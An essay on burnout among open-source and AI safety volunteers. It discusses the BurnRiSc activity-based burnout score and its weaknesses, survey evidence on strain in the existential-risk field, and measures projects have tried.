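A volunteer who quietly stops working can do more harm than one who openly resigns. Suppose a volunteer promises to clean a dataset by June, gets busy in April, and admits only in August that she won't do it. If she had given up the task in April, somebody else could have finished it on time. She probably kept quiet because she still meant to do it or because she was embarrassed. A project can make giving up a task easier by agreeing at the start that any task goes back on the list after three weeks without news, and that nobody will think worse of the person who had it.

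Fading may also be an early stage of burnout, which by definition includes withdrawal. A maintainer usually cannot tell without asking whether a volunteer has found a new hobby or dreads opening the inbox.

### What burnout means

The World Health Organization describes burnout as a syndrome resulting from chronic workplace stress that has not been successfully managed. Psychologists measure it with questionnaires. The most established, the Maslach Burnout Inventory, covers emotional exhaustion, cynicism about the work, and a reduced sense of accomplishment, though some researchers doubt that the last belongs in the definition of burnout. The Oldenburg Burnout Inventory covers exhaustion and disengagement and averages them into one score. It is free to use, whereas the Maslach inventory is proprietary.

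In the theory behind the Oldenburg inventory, every job has demands, which take effort, and resources, which help people meet the demands or recover from them. Burnout develops when demands exceed resources for a long time. High demands mainly lead to exhaustion, and a lack of resources mainly leads to disengagement.

For a volunteer who maintains an evaluation suite, the demands include pull requests, bug reports and complaints. The resources include free evenings, help from others, thanks, and the freedom to say no. If she has six hours a week and the requests need eight, she will be about 100 hours behind after a year, even if she never misses an evening. An employee could ask a manager to move some of the work to a colleague, but a volunteer usually has no manager, and people can send her requests for free. AI-written contributions increase the demands. For red-teamers, distressing material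 is also a demand.

The theory also explains why long hours are a poor sign of burnout. Someone who spends 30 hours a week on a problem she chose, with good colleagues, may be less burned out than someone who spends five hours a week apologising to strangers for slow replies.

### BurnRiSc, a burnout score from public activity

Questionnaires miss the people who matter most, because those furthest into burnout are the least likely to fill one in. Community managers' dashboards, as Feng and colleagues found, mostly show a decline too late. In Sanko, Tian and Guizani (2026), *BurnRiSc*, a program of that name tries to estimate the two Oldenburg dimensions from what a person does in public on GitHub. It works in five steps:

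1. The program collects one person's saved changes, pull requests, reviews and comments in a project. It skips bots and anyone with less than three years of history.
2. For each month it calculates 14 signals. Seven stand for exhaustion, such as more activity outside the person's usual ten-hour window, a narrower vocabulary, and sentences that resemble "running on empty". Seven stand for disengagement, such as fewer changes, abandoned pull requests, and more use of "I" compared with "we".
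3. It compares each signal with that person's own past. It ranks the month against all earlier months, ranks the four-month trend against earlier trends, and averages the two ranks.
4. It smooths the results over several months and adjusts them so that ordinary months score low. A signal in the middle of the person's own range (0.5) becomes 0.23, while a signal at 0.8 becomes 0.77.
5. It takes a weighted average of the seven signals in each dimension, then averages the two dimensions. If the final score stays above 0.412 for three months in a row, the person counts as at risk.

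For example, someone with 0.5 for exhaustion and 0.4 for disengagement scores 0.45, which is high enough for a warning if it lasts. The threshold is fairly low, because if all 14 signals were equal, they would need to reach only about 0.61 to meet it, on a personal scale where 0.5 is normal.

Comparing people with themselves is sensible because maintainers differ widely in how much they normally do. The researchers fitted the weights to known cases, and activity at unusual hours and a fall in the number of changes received by far the largest weights. Roughly, then, the score rises when people do less and work at unusual hours.

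Sanko and colleagues tested the program on 68 contributors to ten projects. Ten of them had said publicly that they were burned out. Another 12 had not, but their activity had collapsed in a similar way. The other 46 served as a comparison group.

Sustained high scores preceded 6 of the 10 disclosures by 6 to 15 months. Counting single peaks as well raises this to 8 of 10. The program also flagged the remaining two people, but 40 and 52 months before they disclosed anything, which is too early to mean much.

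Of the 46 comparison contributors, 11 crossed the threshold at some point. Sanko and colleagues point out that some of them may have burned out without telling anybody, so not all 11 are necessarily false alarms. But the program's warnings were also often poorly timed for the people who did burn out. Of the 17 sustained warnings in their ten records, seven fell within the two years before the disclosure, seven came earlier, and three came afterwards.

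The researchers also set the weights and the threshold using the same 68 people, which makes the results look better than they should. They then refitted the weights ten times, each time leaving out a different one of the ten people who had disclosed burnout. Seven of the ten still had a higher peak score than 80% of the comparison group, compared with about two expected by chance. So the signals do seem to be related to burnout. But this check used each person's highest score at any time, and two of the ten peaked after they had disclosed.

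### Whether to screen volunteers

Suppose a foundation ran BurnRiSc on 100 maintainers, ten of whom were heading for burnout. At the rates above, it would flag eight of those ten and about 22 of the others, so roughly one in four flagged people would be heading for burnout. This estimate is somewhat too pessimistic, because the 11 false alarms built up over whole careers, and a check covering two years should produce fewer.

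Sanko and colleagues deliberately accept false alarms, because asking somebody who is fine how they are takes a few minutes, while missing somebody who is not may harm their health and leave the project without its maintainer. Calefato and colleagues cite a study in which 59% of projects did not survive the departure of the developers they most depended on. This is a good reason to ask people how they are, but a weaker reason to calculate a score first.

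One objection is that nobody in the data agreed to have their state of mind assessed. The activity data and the code are both public, so an employer or a funder could run the program too. An applicant for a six-month grant would not want the funder to know that she scored 0.45 in March. Sanko and colleagues warn that people will hide the signs if a score can affect their standing. They say a warning should prompt people to reflect on how they feel, not lead to an evaluation by someone else. But they also present it as an advantage that a project could monitor its contributors in the background, without surveys or conversations. It is hard to see how a project could do that and still leave the evaluation to the contributor.

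BurnRiSc could also easily mistake a new job for burnout. A student who takes a full-time job will probably contribute less and work later in the evening, and those are the two signals with the most weight in the score. Miller and colleagues found that job changes like this are the most common reason for leaving. AI agents can also distort the score, because they can keep a person's contribution count high after that person has lost interest, and can write the messages that the program uses to try to detect fatigue.

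For now, the program would be of little use to many AI safety projects because it needs three years of history. Inspect Evals, for example, is only about two years old. The program also can't assess newcomers, who leave most often.

Volunteers could reasonably run the program on their own accounts and keep the result to themselves. Running it on other people without asking them seems wrong on the present evidence. A maintainer with ten regular volunteers could ask each of them twice a year whether they would like less to do. Each round takes perhaps an hour, and it would also reach people whose trouble started only recently.

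### Strain among people working on existential risk

The most direct evidence on strain in the field comes from a 2026 survey by Spencer Greenberg, who runs the self-improvement website ClearerThinking.org. He described it in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice nonprofit. The respondents worked on causes such as existential risk (threats to humanity's survival), AI and animal welfare. Most were between 25 and 45 and had spent less than ten years in their field.

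The most common problem was difficulty switching off from work, which 68% reported. Some 60% had imposter syndrome (the fear of not being good enough for the job), 59% had some experience of burnout, 56% reported guilt, and 54% reported anxiety about the work. About half (52%) said such problems at least moderately harmed their effectiveness, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving. Very few seemed to have a clinical anxiety or depressive disorder.

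These figures are worrying but imprecise. Between about 60 and 110 people answered, depending on the question, so even a random sample would have a margin of error of 9 to 12 percentage points. This sample probably wasn't random. People who find the work hard are more likely to finish a survey about how hard it is, while people who burned out and left the field would not have been asked. These biases have opposite effects, and nobody knows which is larger.

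Greenberg noted that burnout can mean anything from losing motivation to being too stressed to function, so the 59% is not the share who would score highly on the Maslach or Oldenburg burnout inventory. The published results do not separate AI safety from the other causes, or volunteers from employees. Volunteers can stop more easily than employees, which should help, but they are also more likely to be doing the work on top of a full-time job.

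### High stakes or insecure careers

Some people think the stakes cause the strain. If you believe everyone might die within ten years, you can always find a reason to answer one more message, and it is hard to justify an evening of board games. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Greenberg, had talked to therapists whose clients work on these risks. The therapists described a permanent low-grade state of emergency, in which people compulsively check the news and feel they cannot slow down. Greenberg added that weighing the evidence for and against a fear, a standard exercise for anxiety, is little use to these clients because their fear comes from having already weighed the evidence.

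The rival explanation is career insecurity. Many people in AI safety are young, compete for few permanent jobs and live from one short grant or fellowship to the next. People with insecure careers in fields unrelated to extinction risk also struggle. In a survey of about 7,600 postdoctoral researchers that *Nature* published in 2020, 51% had considered leaving science because of work-related mental health concerns, slightly more than the 45% in Greenberg's survey. A later meta-analysis estimated that about 24% of doctoral students had clinically significant symptoms of depression and 17% had symptoms of anxiety.

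This comparison shows that a field can reach such figures without existential stakes, though the stakes may still contribute in AI safety. Postdocs may have even less security than people in AI safety, in which case something else must be making up the difference. The surveys also asked different questions of different kinds of people, and *Nature*'s respondents chose to take part too, so a gap of six points means very little.

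Comparing volunteers could help settle whether the strain comes mainly from the stakes or from job insecurity. A software engineer with a permanent job at a bank, who writes evaluations at night because she fears for her children, faces the stakes without the insecurity. A graduate who volunteers in the hope of a first job in the field faces both. If volunteers like these were equally strained, the stakes would probably be the main cause, and if only the graduates were strained, it would probably be the insecurity. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison, though it would take only two extra questions in the next survey.

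Greenberg suggested another cause that could affect both of them. People may compete over how much they can endure because they believe others will admire them for working the hardest. Rodriguez admitted that she wanted to work more partly because she wanted to be admired, although she had thought her only motive was to do good.

I suspect that job insecurity explains much of the strain among people who want a career in the field, and that the stakes of the work matter more for volunteers who already have a secure job. Longer grants would help the first group but not the second, who need colleagues who take weekends off without apologising for it.

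### What projects have tried

Sanko and colleagues argue that researchers have not been able to find out what reduces burnout in open source because they had no practical way to measure it. There are a few measured effects on related outcomes and a good deal of untested advice.

One study found that GitHub users worked slightly less on weekends after the site removed its streak counters, and another found that emails from Zooniverse brought back some lapsed volunteers. Neither study measured exhaustion, and a reminder that a contented volunteer welcomes could feel like pressure to someone who is burned out. A project that sends such emails should say plainly that no reply is needed.

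EleutherAI presumably relieved some tired volunteers by hiring them, but nobody measured their exhaustion before or after. Linåker and colleagues interviewed ten maintainers, who emphasised funding, better work-life balance, and early action against social pressure and abuse. These are reasonable suggestions from people who know the job, but the researchers did not test them.

Handovers have let tired or busy people leave without feeling that they had ended the project. When the original developer of PyVo, a tool for getting data from astronomical archives, took a job that left no time for it, the larger Astropy community took it over and has kept it going. Another respondent in the Astropy survey gave a package to a related project "in the hopes that someone would pick it up". The PyVo handover was clearly better, because somebody had agreed to take over. A third respondent suggested pairing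 nearly abandoned packages with graduate students who could take them on. This would work for interpretability tools too, as long as the students did not have to take on the whole backlog at once.

People in AI safety can also get therapy and peer support. Rethink Wellbeing, a nonprofit, runs free peer-led groups based on cognitive behavioural therapy, and its staff think these may add four to eight productive hours a week, which would be a very large effect. But people tend to join such groups when they feel worst, and many would have improved anyway, so a comparison with people on a waiting list would be much more convincing than this estimate.

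Open AI safety projects could collect better evidence cheaply, because the Oldenburg inventory is free. TransformerLens, Inspect Evals and the Evaluation Harness could invite their regular contributors to fill it in anonymously every six months and pool the answers, since each project alone has too few people. If a project then tried a change, such as accepting no pull requests for one month each year, it could see whether its scores improved compared with the other projects' scores. The projects should also invite everyone who has left since the last round, with a single question for those who find the whole form too much.
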